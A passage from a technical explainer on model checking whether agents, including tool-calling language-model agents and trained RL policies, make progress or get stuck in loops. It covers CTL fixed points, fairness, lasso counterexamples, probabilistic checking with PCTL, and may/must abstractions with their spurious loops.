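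Repetition therefore has to refer to a chosen part of the state, such as the current web page, the contents of the files or the latest tool call with its arguments. If this part has finitely many possible values, each can be a label, and plain CTL is enough. For a value a,

a ∧ EF(¬a ∧ EF a)

means that the chosen part has the value a now and can change and then change back.

The choice of which part of the state to compare can hide a loop. If that part includes a timestamp or a request number, identical retries all look different. If "menu-open" and "menu-closed" both count as "in the menu", an agent that alternates between them appears to stand still. Beneš and colleagues describe the same effect in cells, where an apparent steady state may be an oscillation in genes that the experiment didn't measure.

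Leaving out too much can create loops, as in the earlier example of an agent that gives up after the third failure. If a modeller merges all its queries and errors into one state called "trying" and keeps every transition between them, "trying" has a transition to itself. *Branching Bisimulation Learning* (Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter rule: a merged state has a transition to itself only if *every* original state in it has a successor that is also in it. After the third error the agent can only give up, so under this rule "trying" has no loop.

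A detail is safe to ignore if states that differ only in that detail are bisimilar, because bisimilar states satisfy the same CTL formulas. For example, a failure count is safe to ignore if neither the policy nor the labels depend on it. A count that makes the agent give up after three failures isn't safe to ignore, because the agent can retry after the second failure but not after the third.

A language-model agent's transcript usually fails the test too, because the model's next action can depend on anything in it. The tenth identical error message may lead the model to try something else even though the first nine didn't. A repeated tool call is therefore evidence that the agent is stuck, but it doesn't prove that the agent will make the same call again.

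## How does a model checker find a loop, and what changes when the agent acts at random?

A model checker takes a finite Kripke structure and a formula, and computes the states where the formula is true. For formulas about progress, it mostly searches for cycles in a graph.

### Labelling the states

The CTL algorithm that Clarke and colleagues published in 1986 labels each state with the parts of a formula that are true there, working from the smallest part to the largest. For AG EF done, it starts with done, then moves to EF done, and then to the whole formula. Because the smaller parts are already labeled, the algorithm handles only one operator at a time.

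To check EF done, the algorithm starts from "done" and follows the transitions backwards. In the six-state version of the tool example, it labels "done", then "query", then "start" and "error". It never reaches the two menu states, because no path leads from them to "done". AG EF done is true only in "done", because the agent can reach a menu state from every other state.

AF done is harder because it concerns all paths. A state satisfies AF done if it is "done" or if all its successors satisfy AF done, so the set Z of these states must solve the equation

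Z = {done} ∪ {states whose successors all belong to Z}.

The set of all six states also solves this equation, but only by circular reasoning, since "menu-open" would belong to Z because "menu-closed" does, and vice versa. The correct answer is the smallest solution, or least fixed point. The checker finds it by starting with an empty Z and applying the right-hand side until Z stops growing. The first round adds "done". The second adds nothing, because "query" has the successor "error", which isn't in Z. AF done is therefore true only at "done".

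For EG ¬done the same kind of circularity is legitimate, since an agent can go on forever as long as there is always a next state. The equation is

Z = {states other than done} ∩ {states with at least one successor in Z},

and the answer is its largest solution, or greatest fixed point. The checker starts with all states and removes those that fail the condition. The first round removes "done". Each of the other five states has a successor among the five, so the process stops there. EG ¬done is therefore true at exactly the five states where AF done is false, as it should be.

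A graph search gives the same answer. The checker removes "done" and finds the strongly connected components (groups of states in which every state can reach every other) that contain at least one cycle. There are two, query–error and menu-open–menu-closed. The checker then follows transitions backwards from them, which adds "start".

The running time is at most proportional to the length of the formula times the total number of states and transitions. The six-state version has 6 states and 8 transitions, and AG EF done has 7 symbols when written with the basic operators, so the product is 98. However, each additional yes-or-no variable in a system can double the number of states. Clarke and colleagues thought their method practical for up to a few thousand states. Later "symbolic" model checkers represent whole sets of states as compact diagrams, which suit the fixed-point equations because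 those equations operate on sets.

### Fair cycles and lassos

Fairness constraints restrict which cycles a model checker can accept. Every infinite path in a finite model eventually stays inside one strongly connected component, and a fair path must satisfy every constraint infinitely often. Clarke and colleagues therefore discard the components where some constraint is never satisfied before they search backwards. This multiplies the running time by at most the number of constraints.

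They also outline an extension to conditional constraints, which require q to hold infinitely often if p does. In the tool example, p can be "query" and q can be "done". The query–error component contains "query" but not "done", so a fair path that stays there can't visit "query" infinitely often. Removing "query" leaves only "error", which has no transition to itself. The menu component remains because it contains no queries, whereas the four-state version has no fair cycle left outside "done".

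Clarke and colleagues encountered the endless retry when they tested their checker on a communication protocol with 251 states that resends lost messages. The checker initially rejected the specification because the channel could lose every copy of a message. They then considered only paths that visit the initial state infinitely often, and the protocol passed. This constraint also excludes paths where a fault in the protocol itself prevents it from returning to the initial state. The check still tests whether messages arrive in the right order with the right content, but it is weak evidence that the protocol can't get stuck.

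When AF done is false, the checker can return a lasso as a counterexample. It starts in a state that satisfies EG ¬done and moves from successor to successor among such states until one of them recurs. From "start" in the six-state version, it may return either of these:

- start, then query, error, query, error, …
- start, query, error, then menu-open, menu-closed, menu-open, menu-closed, …

The order of the search determines which one the user sees. A user who sees the retry loop and dismisses it as bad luck with the tool may never learn about the menu, so it is worth excluding that loop with a constraint and running the check again.

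A short lasso is easier to understand, but with fairness constraints the shortest is hard to find. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues prove in *Efficient Generation of Counterexamples and Witnesses in Symbolic Model Checking* (1995) that the problem is NP-complete. Suppose each of the n states is its own fairness constraint. The cycle must then visit every state, so a lasso of length n exists exactly when some cycle passes through each state once. Deciding whether such a cycle exists is a well-known NP-complete problem. Their method extends a path to the nearest constraint, then to the nearest remaining one until none remain, and finally tries to close the cycle. It tends to find short lassos but doesn't guarantee the shortest.

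A lasso cannot explain every failure. When AG EF done is false, the checker can show a path from "start" to "menu-open", but no single path proves that "done" is unreachable from there. To see that, the user needs the set of all states reachable from "menu-open", which here contains only the two menu states.

### Turning a stall into a safety violation

Many industrial tools check only safety properties, for which they search for a reachable bad state. Biere, Artho and Schuppan (2002), in *Liveness Checking as Safety Checking*, show how to use them for progress as well. They extend the state with two history variables:

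- a copy of one earlier state, which is empty at first and which the system may fill once, at any step
- a flag that records whether p has been true so far

AF p then fails exactly when the extended system can reach a state that equals the saved copy while the flag is still off. Which state will recur isn't known in advance, so the checker explores every possible choice of when to save. In the tool example, one run goes from "start" to "query", saves "query" as it moves to "error", and then returns to "query". The current state now equals the copy and the agent hasn't finished, so the checker reports a violation after three steps.

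This works because, in a finite model, the agent can avoid p forever exactly when it can reach a cycle with p false on the way there and throughout the cycle. If such a cycle exists, one of the guesses saves a state on it. For AG AF progress, one has to reset the flag when saving the state, since progress made before the cycle doesn't count. Each fairness constraint needs another flag to record whether the cycle has met it.

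The cost is a larger state space. A model with |S| states becomes one with

2 · |S| · (|S| + 1)

states, so 6 states become 84 and a thousand become about two million. If a state takes n bits, the state and its copy together take 2n + 1, and the flag takes one more. Symbolic checkers cope better than these numbers suggest, because the number of search steps grows only by a constant factor relative to the longest shortest path between two states of the original model.

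Biere and colleagues tested the method on the FireWire standard, in which devices on a bus elect a leader. When two devices compete, each waits either a short or a long time, and they try again if both choose the same wait. Without a fairness constraint, they could tie forever. For four devices with two ports each, the usual method took 357 seconds to prove that an election always ends, and the safety version took 1,376 seconds. Across all the correct models, the safety version needed up to about six times as much time and memory, but it finds the shortest possible counterexamples.

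*A Liveness Checking Algorithm that Counts* (Claessen and Sörensson, 2012) avoids saving a copy of the state. If every path of a finite system eventually stays free of errors, the number of errors on a path has some upper limit k. The program tries to prove that errors never occur, then that at most one occurs, then at most two, and each of these is a safety property. This works for the agent that waits as long as it likes, errs once and stops, because it never makes more than one error, however late that error comes. When the property is false, the program keeps raising k without end, so it needs a separate search for counterexamples. On 52 hardware problems, it solved as many as the state-saving method did within the longest time limit.

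### Adding probabilities

So far, a transition has been either possible or impossible. A Markov chain also gives each transition a probability that depends only on the current state, and the probabilities out of each state add up to 1. The endless retry is still a path in the four-state version, but if the tool succeeds with a fixed positive probability on each try, that path has probability zero.

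This gives AG EF done a second meaning. If a Markov chain is finite and the agent never leaves "done", AG EF done is true at a state exactly when the agent reaches "done" from there with probability one. Katoen's lecture slides *Advanced model checking* state this for any set of goal states that the chain cannot leave. The proof has two halves:

- If AG EF done is false, the agent can reach a trap. The path to the trap has finitely many steps, each with positive probability, so the agent falls into the trap with positive probability and then never finishes.
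- If AG EF done is true, there is a path to "done" from every state the agent can reach, and it takes fewer than n steps in a chain with n states. Let p be the smallest probability among these paths. In every n steps, the agent then has a chance of at least p of finishing. The probability that it is still unfinished after k such blocks is at most (1 − p)ᵏ, which tends to zero.

The proof uses only the fact that the probabilities are positive, not their size. Katoen, in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, concludes more generally that whether a property of a finite Markov chain holds with probability one depends only on the chain's graph.

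Suppose that each query in the four-state version succeeds with probability 0.1, independently of the earlier ones. The agent finishes with probability one and needs 1/0.1 = 10 queries on average. The probability that it finishes within 20 queries is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88,

and it takes 44 queries to raise this to 0.99. If the success probability were one in a million, the agent would still finish with probability one, but after a million queries on average.

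In the six-state version, let the agent move to the menu after an error with probability 0.2 and retry with probability 0.8. Let x be the probability that it eventually finishes, starting from "query". Either the query succeeds at once, or it fails, the agent retries and everything starts again, so

x = 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.8 · x,

which gives x = 0.1/0.28 = 5/14, or about 0.36. The other 9/14 of runs end in the menu. Even rare wrong turns add up, because the agent risks one after every error. If it entered the menu after only 1 percent of errors, about 8 percent of runs would still end there.

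Larger chains need one such equation for each state, but the equations can have more than one solution. For the two menu states, they require only that both have the same probability of success, so any number satisfies them. As with AF done, the correct solution is the smallest one. To find it, a model checker first uses the graph to identify the states that cannot reach "done", sets their probability to zero, and then solves the equations for the rest.

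### Infinite chains

Suppose that at each step a software-repair agent fixes one bug with probability 1/3 and introduces a new one with probability 2/3. It stops when no bugs are left. The state is the number of bugs, which has no upper limit. AG EF done is true, since from n bugs the agent could make n fixes in a row, but on average the number of bugs rises.

Let x be the probability of ever finishing from one bug. If the agent's next step adds a bug, it has to get from two bugs to one and then from one to none, and each of these has probability x. Therefore

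x = 1/3 + (2/3)x².

The solutions are 1 and 1/2, and the smaller one is correct, so an agent that starts with one bug finishes with probability 1/2. One that starts with ten finishes in about one run in a thousand. The earlier proof fails because the shortest path from n bugs has probability (1/3)ⁿ, so there is no smallest positive p.

Swapping the two probabilities gives x = 1 by the same calculation. The swap doesn't change the graph, and whether a CTL formula holds depends only on the graph and its labels. So no CTL formula can express "reaches the goal with probability one" for all Markov chains. Katoen also gives this result.

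A modeller can make the chain finite by capping the count at 20 bugs, so that any further bug leaves it at 20, but this changes the result. In the capped model, the agent finishes with probability one, although it takes more than three million steps on average when it starts from a single bug. Without the cap, the agent has a positive probability of never finishing.

An agent with memory can also fail in this way without getting any further from its goal. Suppose its attempts succeed with probability 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16 and so on, because each error added to its memory makes it more likely to err again. Success is possible at every attempt, yet the agent never succeeds with probability 1/2.

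### PCTL and trained policies

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hansson and Jonsson described in a 1994 paper, replaces A and E with bounds on probability. The formula P≥0.9(F done) means that the agent eventually finishes with probability at least 0.9. A number on the temporal operator limits the steps, so F≤40 means "within 40 steps", which is enough for 20 queries in the tool example. With the probabilities above, these are the values at "start":

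| Formula | Four states | Six states |
|---|---|---|
| AF done | false | false |
| P≥1(F done) | true | false |
| P≥0.85(F≤40 done) | true | false |
| EG ¬done | true | true |
| P>0(G ¬done) | false | true |

The last formula means that the agent stalls with positive probability. Unlike EG ¬done, it ignores the endless retry and detects the menu.

A model checker can check a PCTL formula on a given finite Markov chain with graph searches and arithmetic. But no algorithm can decide in general whether some Markov chain satisfies a given PCTL formula. Kučera (2025) proved this in *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic*, settling a question that had been open for thirty years.

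Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, apply PCTL to neural networks that choose their actions at random. Their method needs a model of the environment that gives, for each state and action, the probabilities of the next states. It then builds the Markov chain in three steps:

1. Start in the initial state and run the network to get the probability of each action.
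2. Add every state that an action with positive probability can lead to, and repeat until no new states appear.
3. For each pair of states, multiply the probability of each action by the probability that it leads from one to the other, and add up the results.

In one example, the network chooses "up" in state A with probability 0.3, and "up" leads from A to B with probability 0.2. No other action leads to B, so the chain moves from A to B with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The model checker Storm then evaluates the formula on the finished chain. The method only needs the network's outputs, so the number of layers doesn't matter.

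Gross and Spieker tested three small games. In Freeway, a chicken crosses a road, in Crazy Climber a player climbs a wall while objects fall, and in Avoidance an agent dodges two moving obstacles. They compared each random policy with a deterministic version that always takes the most probable action:

| Probability | Deterministic version | Random policy |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway: reaches the other side | 0.7 (123 states, 2.5 s) | 0.7 (496 states, 11 s) |
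| Crazy Climber: ever collides | 0.0 (8,192 states, 146 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 1,313 s) |
| Avoidance: collides within 100 steps | 0.84 (625 states, 1.5 s) | 0.84 (15,625 states, 1,325 s) |

The theory predicts the collision probability of 1.0 in Crazy Climber. In a finite chain, if a collision remains possible from every state the player can reach, it eventually happens with probability one, however small the risk at each step. The result therefore doesn't show that the policy is bad at avoiding collisions. The probability of a collision within a limited number of steps, as in Avoidance, would be more informative.

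In all these checks, the random policy reached exactly as many states as Gross and Spieker found in the environment with no policy, as one would expect of a network that gives every action a nonzero probability. Two such policies in the same environment produce the same graph, so they also get the same result for progress, that is, whether they reach the goal with probability one, even if one of them is untrained. To learn anything about the training, one has to look at probabilities below one, deadlines or average times.

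A single probability may also not explain why an agent fails. The Freeway agent doesn't reach the other side in 30 percent of runs, but P(F goal) alone doesn't show whether the chicken gets hit by a car or stalls forever. A second query could compute the probability that the chicken either crosses or gets hit. Subtracting that from 1 would give the probability that it stalls forever.

The deterministic version of a policy can differ just as much on loops. Two actions that undo each other may each be the most probable choice in their own state. The deterministic version then alternates between them forever, whereas the random policy eventually takes another action. A check must therefore use the version that will run. Raviv and Kugler (2023), in *Prediction and Control of Stochastic Agents Using Formal Methods*, use both versions during training. They test whether the deterministic version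 reaches the goal with an ordinary model checker and feed its counterexamples back into the training. They also use a probabilistic checker to compute the random policy's chance of success. On FrozenLake grids of 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 tiles, ordinary training gave almost no chance of reaching the goal, and their method raised it considerably. They describe the work as early-stage.

Gross (2025), in *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking*, extends the approach to several agents by recording in the state whose turn it is. The policies always take their most probable action, so all the randomness comes from the game. For a simplified Pokémon battle that was nearly over, the chain had 6,720 states and the check took 401 seconds. A model of the game without the trained policies ran out of memory at more than 31 million states. But for a complete battle, Gross's method didn't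 finish within 24 hours.

These methods list states one at a time, so they work only if the states and actions are discrete. Gross and Spieker also require a policy without memory. One could add the memory to the state, but the number of states would grow with the number of values the memory can take. For policies with continuous inputs, other researchers group the states and work with ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones.

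## Which verdicts on a finite abstraction also hold for the agent?

A policy that reads camera images, or an agent that counts its failures without limit, has too many states for a model checker to list. The usual solution is to divide the states into finitely many cells and check the formula on the cells. All states in a cell have the same labels, which become the cell's labels. Whether the verdict also holds for the agent depends on the rule for drawing edges between cells and on whether the formula uses "on all paths" or "on some path".

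### Edges that at least one state can take

Under the standard rule, there is an edge, called a may-edge, from cell C to cell D if at least one state in C has a successor in D. The cells and their may-edges form an over-approximation of the agent, because every path of the agent corresponds to a path along may-edges. If the agent moves through s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the corresponding path is [s₀], [s₁], [s₂], …, where [s] is the cell that contains s.

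Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, prove that if a formula is true of such an abstraction, it is also true of the real system, provided that the formula uses A but not E and applies negation only to labels. The CTL formulas of this kind make up the fragment ACTL. It includes AF done and AG AF progress, but not AG EF done or ¬AF done (equivalent to EG ¬done).

The claim is that an ACTL formula true at the cell [s] is also true at the state s. The proof builds the formula up from its parts:

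- A label, or the negation of a label, has the same value at s and at [s].
- If the claim holds for f and g, it also holds for f ∧ g and f ∨ g.
- Suppose AX f is true at [s], and let s′ be any successor of s. A may-edge leads from [s] to [s′], so f is true at [s′] and therefore at s′.
- Suppose A[f U g] is true at [s], and take any path from s. The matching path of cells reaches a cell where g is true, and f is true at every cell before it. The same then holds for the states on the agent's path.

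AF is a special case of the last step, and AG works the same way.

A formula can be true of the agent but false of an over-approximation. For example, merging the queries and errors of the earlier agent that gives up after its third failure into one cell, "trying", gives that cell a may-edge to itself. A path in the abstraction can then stay there forever, so AF(done ∨ gave up) is false of the abstraction, though it is true of the agent. A counterexample on an over-approximation therefore may not match any path of the agent, and someone has to check whether it does.

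Extra may-edges don't invalidate the proof, since they only add paths. This helps because finding exactly the right edges can be as hard as the original problem. Clarke and colleagues derive the edges from a program's text, one operation at a time, without building the full system. In one example, they wanted to show that a circuit for sorting eight 16-bit numbers eventually puts them in order and keeps them that way, which has the form AF AG. Their abstraction replaces each number with a bit that records whether the number is smaller than a threshold c. If the numbers below c end up in front for every c, the circuit sorts correctly.

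Saribatur and Eiter (2018), in *Towards Abstraction in ASP with an Application on Reasoning about Agent Policies*, apply over-approximation to agents. They write the policy and its environment as logical rules in answer set programming (ASP), so that each solution describes one possible run. In their example, a robot searches a grid for a missing person without knowing where the obstacles are. The policy sends the robot to the farthest point it is considering, or to the person once the robot sees them. The policy works if AF caught is true in every initial state. An n × n grid has more than 2^(n·n) states, because obstacles can be anywhere.

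The abstraction merges the grid positions into four regions and rewrites the rules so that every real run has an abstract counterpart. In the example, the abstraction allowed a run in which the robot moved from the north-west region to the north-east and stayed there without finding the person. The real policy would have sent the robot back to the north-west, so this counterexample was false. It disappeared once the abstraction also recorded which region contained the farthest point and whether that point was at least half a grid away.

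On a 64 × 64 grid, searching for a counterexample without abstraction ran out of time or memory. With abstraction, candidate counterexamples were easy to find, but in the worst case a user has to reject every false one before finding a real one. Saribatur and Eiter describe these results as preliminary.

### Edges that every state can take

A must-edge leads from C to D only if *every* state in C has a successor in D. The cells and their must-edges form an under-approximation. For any path along must-edges, the agent has a matching path from every state in the first cell, so if a formula that uses only E is true of the under-approximation, it is also true of the agent.

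A cycle of must-edges without progress proves that the agent itself can stall. Suppose the cycle runs through the cells C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ and back to C₁, and none of them is labeled "progress". From any state in C₁ the agent can move to some state in C₂, from there to some state in C₃, and so on around the cycle forever.

A cycle of must-edges in the abstraction can prove EG ¬done even if the agent never returns to the same state. For example, suppose the four-state tool agent also keeps an unlimited count of its failures. One cell contains all its queries and another all its errors, whatever the count. Every query can fail and every error leads to a retry, so must-edges connect the two cells in both directions. This proves EG ¬done at any query, although the count grows with each failure and so no state repeats along the run.

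To establish EF EG ¬progress, one must also show that the agent can reach the cycle. Either a path of must-edges from the initial cell or a recorded run that enters a cell on the cycle shows this. Leaving out must-edges is safe because it only removes paths, so an edge that might not be real should count as a may-edge but not as a must-edge.

For the main patterns, the two kinds of edges divide the work like this:

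| Formula | What proves it | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| AF done | over-approximation | under-approximation: a must-path that avoids "done" forever |
| AG AF progress | over-approximation | under-approximation: a reachable must-cycle without progress |
| EF EG ¬progress | under-approximation: the same must-cycle | over-approximation: AG AF progress is true there |
| AG EF done | both: a must-path to "done" from every cell that may-edges can reach | both: a must-path to a cell from which no may-path leads to "done" |

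To guarantee that AG EF done also holds for the agent, the abstraction must neither omit paths the agent can take nor add paths it can't. AG covers every state the agent might reach, so an omitted path could hide a state from which done is unreachable. EF requires a path to done from each of those states, and an added path could make done look reachable when it isn't.

An over-approximation can still prove AG EF done if it satisfies the stronger property AG AF done. Clarke and colleagues recommend a similar approach for showing that a system never deadlocks. In a footnote, one of them adds that the stronger property is the better goal anyway, since he prefers "systems that will do something useful to those that might". But an agent that retries an unreliable tool doesn't satisfy AG AF done without a fairness constraint, so this approach often fails for the agents where recovery matters most.

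### A cell with a stuck state

Suppose an agent has sent a query to a tool. If the query is well formed, the next state is "done". If it contains a mistake, the agent resends it unchanged forever, so the only successor of this state is itself. Now put both states in a cell called "sent". The may-edges are:

- sent → sent
- sent → done
- done → done

AG EF done is true of this over-approximation because "sent" has an edge to "done", but it is false of the agent with the faulty query, which never leaves "sent". An agent that can succeed or fail at every attempt has the same may-edges, so analyzing these edges alone cannot distinguish the two agents.

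The must-edges don't settle the question either. The faulty query can't move to "done" and the good one can't stay in "sent", so the cell has no outgoing must-edges.

### True, false or unknown

Three-valued checking keeps both kinds of edges in one model and evaluates A on may-edges and E on must-edges. The verdict is "true" if the formula passes this test, "false" if its negation does, and "unknown" if neither does. Negating a formula means moving the negation inwards to the labels, which swaps A and E throughout. "True" and "false" verdicts also hold for the agent. A cell can mix states with different labels, and the label is then "unknown" in that cell.

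Godefroid (2013) states in *May/Must Abstraction-Based Software Model Checking For Sound Verification and Falsification* that checking a may/must abstraction takes the same amount of computation as checking an ordinary over-approximation, but can both prove and disprove any temporal property.

In the six-state version of the tool example, suppose a modeller merges "error", "menu-open" and "menu-closed" into one cell called "trouble". All three states have a successor in "trouble", so it has a must-edge to itself. Only "error" has a transition to "query", so the edge from "trouble" to "query" is a may-edge but not a must-edge. The remaining edges start from cells with a single state and are must-edges too. These are the results at "start":

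| Formula | May-edges only | Three-valued | Six-state agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AF done | false | false | false |
| EF EG ¬done | true | true | true |
| AG EF done | true | unknown | false |

The may-edges hide the trap in the menu. Three-valued checking doesn't find the trap, but it avoids the false assurance.

Sometimes the check returns "unknown" even though the formula has the same value in every system that fits the abstraction. For example, if f is unknown, so is f ∨ ¬f, although every system satisfies it. *On The Expressiveness of 3-Valued Models* proposes another test, generalized model checking, which checks whether at least one system that fits the abstraction satisfies the formula. If none does, the formula is false of the agent. This test wouldn't help with "trouble", since the same abstraction also fits an agent that can always go back to "query".

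Another approach, from Namjoshi's *Abstraction for Branching Time Properties*, builds the abstraction around the formula. It first combines the program with an automaton for the property, then adds transitions where the property concerns all successors and removes them where it needs only one.

### When more cells don't help

Splitting some cells may resolve an "unknown" verdict, but for some agents no finite number of cells is enough. An example is the software-repair agent from the discussion of infinite chains, which fixes or introduces one bug at each step and satisfies AG EF done.

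Suppose an abstraction with m cells proved this. The agent can reach states with any number of bugs, so some cell contains states with infinitely many different bug counts. A must-path would have to lead from that cell to "done", and the shortest such path has fewer than m steps. Every state in the cell could then reach "done" in fewer than m steps. But some states in the cell have more than m bugs, and each step fixes at most one, so those states need more than m steps.

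Dams and Namjoshi (2004), in *The Existence of Finite Abstractions for Branching Time Model Checking*, prove this for a similar program, which keeps adding 1 to or subtracting 1 from an integer with an arbitrary starting value. Their result also holds when the abstraction has overlapping cells or fairness constraints. But if a formula that uses only A is true of a system, some finite over-approximation with suitable fairness constraints is enough to prove it.

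### Cells whose states behave alike

If every may-edge is also a must-edge, every CTL formula has the same truth value on the abstraction as it does for the agent. This is because the cells then form a bisimulation, meaning that if one state in a cell can move to another cell, all the others can too. Merging only "menu-open" and "menu-closed" in the tool example has this effect, as long as no formula mentions the two states separately. AG EF done is then false on the abstraction, as it is for the agent.

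Requiring an abstraction to be exact limits how much it can simplify. Clarke and colleagues, who define exactness even more strictly, found that their definition generally allows very little simplification. One reason is that bisimulation preserves the number of steps. The repair agent can finish in one step from one bug but not from two, so the formula EX done separates these states. Longer formulas separate all the others, so every number of bugs needs its own cell.

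Abate and colleagues relax this by dropping the next-step operator X, so a formula can't express how many steps the agent spends among states that look the same. Two states can then share a cell if each path from either state has a matching path from the other that visits the same cells in the same order, even if the two paths spend different numbers of steps in each cell. This relation, a stutter-insensitive bisimulation, preserves all formulas of CTL* without X, including every pattern in the table above.

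An abstraction can safely ignore how many steps an agent spends in a cell only if the number is finite. An agent that stays in one cell forever (researchers call this divergence) may never reach its goal, in which case AF done must be false. An agent that spends a thousand steps in the cell and then leaves should pass. This is why the stricter rule mentioned earlier gives a cell an edge to itself only if every state in it has a successor there. For example, an agent might count down from 1,000 to 0 and then be done, with all the positive numbers in one cell. Every number above 1 has a successor in that cell, so the may-rule would add an edge from the cell to itself and make AF done false. But 1 has no successor there, so the stricter rule adds no such edge, and AF done is true.

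To show that the cells are correct, one needs a ranking function r that assigns a natural number to each pair of states. Let s and t be in the same cell, and suppose s can move to s′. At least one of these conditions must then hold:

- t can move to a state in the same cell as s′.
- s′ is still in the cell of s, and r(s′, s′) < r(s, s). The agent is moving within the cell but can't do so forever in this way.
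- t can move to some t′ in its own cell with r(s′, t′) < r(s′, t). It can't match the move yet, but it gets closer to a state that can.

The repair agent meets these conditions with only two cells, "bugs left" and "done". Suppose s has one bug and fixes it, while t has five. t can't move to "done" in one step, but it can go to four bugs, then three, and so on, so the number of bugs in t serves as the rank. "Bugs left" has an edge to itself, since the agent can always introduce another bug, and an edge to "done". AG EF done is true of this two-cell model and hence of the agent. No finite set of must-edges could prove this. As before, the result doesn't mean that the agent is likely to finish.

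### Learning the cells

Abate and colleagues find the cells and the ranking function automatically, for systems whose states are lists of integers and have at most a fixed number of successors. The cells are the leaves of a decision tree that tests linear inequalities, and the ranking function is linear too. Two components take turns:

1. The learner looks for a tree and a ranking function that meet the conditions on a finite sample of pairs of states.
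2. The verifier looks for a pair anywhere in the state space that violates the conditions. If it finds one, the pair joins the sample and the learner tries again.

Both use an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. If no violating pair exists, the cells are correct for all states, including those outside the sample. If the learner can't find a suitable tree, the method adds another layer of tests.

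One example is a program with two integers, x and y, that runs as long as x is positive and repeatedly subtracts one number from the other, with some choices made nondeterministically. The method divides the running states according to whether 2x − y ≤ 0. One of the resulting cells contains exactly the states from which the program can either finish or run forever. The method therefore shows which starting values allow the program to run forever, as well as whether it can.

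In tests on clock-synchronization protocols, one formula required the devices to synchronize again and again. For a correct version of one protocol with 10 million states, a symbolic model checker took 84.6 seconds and the new method took 0.9 seconds. The new method took 2.4 seconds with 62.5 million states and 0.7 seconds with 250 million, while the model checker exceeded the 500-second limit in both cases.

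The branching-time tests covered 22 nondeterministic programs with infinitely many states. T2, the only other available tool for this task, timed out on 17 of 93 formulas. The new method timed out on one program (two of the paper's tables list different ones) and took at most 1.31 seconds on each of the others. An ordinary model checker could then check any formula on the few remaining cells in negligible time.

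These numbers are encouraging for small programs, but none of the benchmarks contains a trained policy, and Abate and colleagues included only the T2 programs they could translate reliably. The method can also fail because some systems have no finite set of cells of this kind. Suppose an agent's starting state determines how many times the tool will fail before it succeeds, and this number has no upper limit. If "query" and "error" are separate labels, each number of failures produces a different sequence of labels, so starting states with different numbers of failures can't share a cell. Dams and Namjoshi use a similar system to show that some systems have no finite abstraction even when the number of steps is ignored.

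Dams and Namjoshi do prove that whenever a system satisfies a CTL formula, there is a finite abstraction, a *focused transition system*, that is enough to prove it. Its size is proportional to the length of the formula. Focused transition systems let a proof split an abstract state into cases. For the repair agent, a state called "can finish" would split into "no bugs left" and "one fix leads to another state that can finish". A fairness constraint rules out choosing the second case forever.

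The theorem gives limited practical help because the abstraction in its proof is essentially the formula itself, rewritten as a transition system. To show that this abstraction fits the repair agent, one still has to argue that the number of bugs can fall to zero from any starting point, and that argument already proves AG EF done directly.

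## Why do finite abstractions show false loops or miss real ones, and what repairs them?

If AF goal holds in an over-approximation, it also holds for the agent. But the check often fails even for an agent that always reaches the goal, because the abstraction contains a spurious loop, a cycle that corresponds to no infinite run of the agent.

### A steady agent with a false loop

Suppose an agent starts at some position x, at most 10, and must get below 1. At each step it moves 0.3 towards the goal. If it starts at 10, it is at 10 − 0.3k after k steps. After 30 steps it is at exactly 1, so it first gets below 1 on step 31.

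Suppose we now divide the positions into cells of width 1: [1, 2), [2, 3) and so on up to [9, 10], plus one cell for the goal. A move from 9.5 to 9.2 stays inside the top cell, so that cell has a may-edge to itself. Every other non-goal cell has one for the same reason. A path in the abstraction can therefore stay in the top cell forever, so AF goal is false there.

The real agent can make at most three moves in a row within one cell, for example from 9.95 to 9.65, 9.35 and 9.05. To take the self-edge a fourth time, the abstract path has to restart from a higher point in the cell. The abstraction allows this because an edge means only that *some* state in the cell can make the move. The next edge can start from a different state than the one where the last edge ended, so the path can move back up by almost a full cell width at every step.

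With cells of width 0.25, a move of 0.3 always leaves the cell, which removes the self-edges. Every edge now leads one or two cells down, so there are no cycles and AF goal is true. This finer abstraction has 37 cells instead of 10.

Cells no wider than the agent's net progress can still produce false loops. Suppose the agent alternates between moving 0.5 forward and 0.2 back, for a net gain of 0.3 every two moves, and the model records which move comes next. With cells of width 0.3, a forward move can lead from [1.9, 2.2) to [1.6, 1.9), as from 2.15 to 1.65, and a backward move can return to the first cell, as from 1.75 to 1.95. The abstraction therefore has a cycle, although no real position can make this round trip. Longer detours need smaller cells, because each abstract transition can start from a different point in the cell than the one where the previous transition ended.

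### How many cells a proof needs

If an over-approximation with n cells and no fairness constraints proves AF goal, then every run reaches the goal in fewer than n steps. At most n − 1 cells lie outside the goal, so a run that took n − 1 steps without reaching it would visit some cell twice. A path could then repeat that cycle forever, and AF goal would be false.

For the agent that needs 31 steps, this means at least 32 cells. 32 cells are also enough, with 30 of width 0.3 between 1 and 10, one for the position 10 itself and one for the goal.

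If the time to the goal has no upper limit, no finite partition can prove AF goal on its own. Pnueli (2008), in *Verification of Progress Properties*, gives the example of a program that counts down from an arbitrary natural number y to zero. Every run ends, but runs can be arbitrarily long, and no finite-state program behaves like that. Podelski and Rybalchenko (2005), in *Transition Predicate Abstraction and Fair Termination*, use the same program. They observe that if one splits the cell "y > 0", one of the parts again has an edge to itself. Splitting it into "y = 1" and "y > 1", for instance, moves the self-edge to "y > 1". (Splitting it into even and odd numbers does remove the self-edges, but it leaves a cycle between the two cells, which is just as bad.)

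The time an agent needs to reach its goal can be unbounded even when its positions are bounded. For example, an agent might start strictly between 0 and 1 and double its distance from 0 at each step, with the goal of reaching at least 1. It needs 10 steps from one thousandth and 20 from one millionth, and the number grows without limit as the starting point approaches 0. In a finite abstraction, the cell next to 0 therefore has an edge to itself, however narrow the cell is.

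Safety properties don't have this problem. Pnueli shows that whenever "p always holds" is true of a system, an abstraction with only two cells can prove it. One cell contains the states that satisfy a suitable invariant, and the other contains the rest. For the agent on the line, the cells "x ≤ 10" and "x > 10" prove that it never goes above 10. The self-edge on "x ≤ 10" doesn't affect this proof, but it would prevent a proof of progress.

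### A spacecraft on a grid

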